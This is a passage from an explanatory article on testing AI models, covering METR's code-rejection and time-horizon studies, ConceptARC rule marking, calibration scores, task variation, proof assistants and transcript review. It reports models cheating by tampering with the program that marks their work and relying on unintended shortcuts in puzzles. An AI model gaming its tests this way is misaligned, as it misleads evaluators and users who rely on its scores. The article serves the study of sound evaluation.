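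A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the rest of the project. The models also didn't get comments and a chance to improve their code, as a human programmer usually would, so METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit to their abilities. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the share of code rejected may have changed since. Still, the study shows that a 60% score on this test would not mean that a model could deliver usable code for 60% of such problems.

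A model can also pass a test by cheating, for instance by tampering with the program that marks its work. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not call any of the three figures robust.

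### Better tests and what they cost

Marking every step catches many errors that checking only the final answer would miss, but it takes skilled people a long time. For each rule in the ConceptARC study, one researcher made a first classification and another reviewed it. When four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Beger and colleagues write that the method would be hard to apply to larger collections and that they know of no automatic substitute.

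Marking mistakes also add up over a long argument. If a marker wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, the chance of at least one wrong objection in a correct 20-step proof is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

An easier method is to ask for something besides the answer. In chess this can be the value of the position, as in DeepMind's test, where always answering "draw" would have scored 87%. In other subjects, a tester can ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. A common score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

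Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right. If it always reports 100% confidence, its average score is 0.30. If it always reports 70%, the score improves to 0.21, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A model that reported 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score 0. Testers therefore need to check whether confidence is lower on wrong answers, as well as whether average confidence matches accuracy. Only 2 of the 28 language-model studies in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey tested calibration, risk or uncertainty.

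Varying the task makes memorised answers and narrow shortcuts less useful. For example, renumbering the colours in an ARC puzzle leaves the intended rule unchanged but breaks a rule based on the code numbers. This check resembles the consistency checks on chess engines. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues suggest that models have adapted too closely to the usual numbering in the main ARC collections as well.

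The new versions need checking too. Mondorf and colleagues found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the puzzles their program first produced, and corrected them. Some shortcuts also survive variation. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This worked for the examples and all the test grids in that puzzle, so only a grid in which the bottom shape filled a larger share than another shape would have exposed the shortcut. Testers have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can design a variation that defeats it.

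In mathematics, a *proof assistant* such as Lean can automatically check every step of a proof written in the program's formal language. If the proof passes, its conclusion follows from the axioms, however strange the method. But the program can't check whether the formal statement expresses the original problem. If a translator accidentally required x to be both above 1 and below 0, no number would meet the conditions, and a model could prove anything about such an x. So people still have to read the statement, even if they can skip the proof. Proof assistants are also of little use for questions that nobody can state formally, such as whether a piece of code is easy to maintain.

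Testers can also read the *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote and did while working on the task. This can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final result, but transcripts can be very long. In Pleiss and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 17,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes, for each novel position. They put that at about 51 pages, which would make more than 25,000 pages for all 500 positions. A reader would probably have to take a sample or use another model to search for suspicious passages, and either method could miss some cheating.

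### When the answer may be enough

All methods that rely on a model's explanation assume that the explanation describes what the model did. In the ConceptARC study, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. That makes the rules useful evidence, but not proof, of how the model found the grid.

Repeated trials give another reason for caution. The researchers ran 48 of the tests three times. o3's grid was right all three times or wrong all three times in 81.3% of these tests, but its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54.3%. o3 may have used different methods on different runs or described the same method differently, and the rules alone don't show which. Experiments like those on Leela's network could help, but they require access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to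 outsiders.

A marker may also reject a sound method because it is unfamiliar. Beger and colleagues stress that they don't consider the unintended rules incorrect. The models received numbers while the people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether people given only the numbers would use the same shortcuts. An unintended rule counts against a model if the aim is to find out whether it uses human ideas, but a rule that always works is as good as any other if the aim is to solve the puzzle.

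Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero's network, choosing ones that were missing from human games but seemed teachable. Four leading grandmasters did better after studying positions that illustrated the ideas. A marker who accepted only familiar reasons might have rejected these ideas.

The route to an answer matters least when someone can check every answer easily and completely. Finding two large prime numbers with a given product is hard, but checking a proposed pair is easy. Suppose a model succeeds at such a task in 30% of independent attempts. After five attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one answer is right, and the user can identify it by checking, without knowing how the model found it.

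Software tests are only a partial check of this kind. A user who keeps asking for attempts until one passes may still get code that a maintainer would refuse. Often a model in use has no check at all, and people rely on its past score to predict how it will do on new tasks. They then need to know whether its method will still work when the task changes. Gemini's average loss of 14 centipawns in familiar positions would have been a very poor forecast of its loss of 729 in novel ones.
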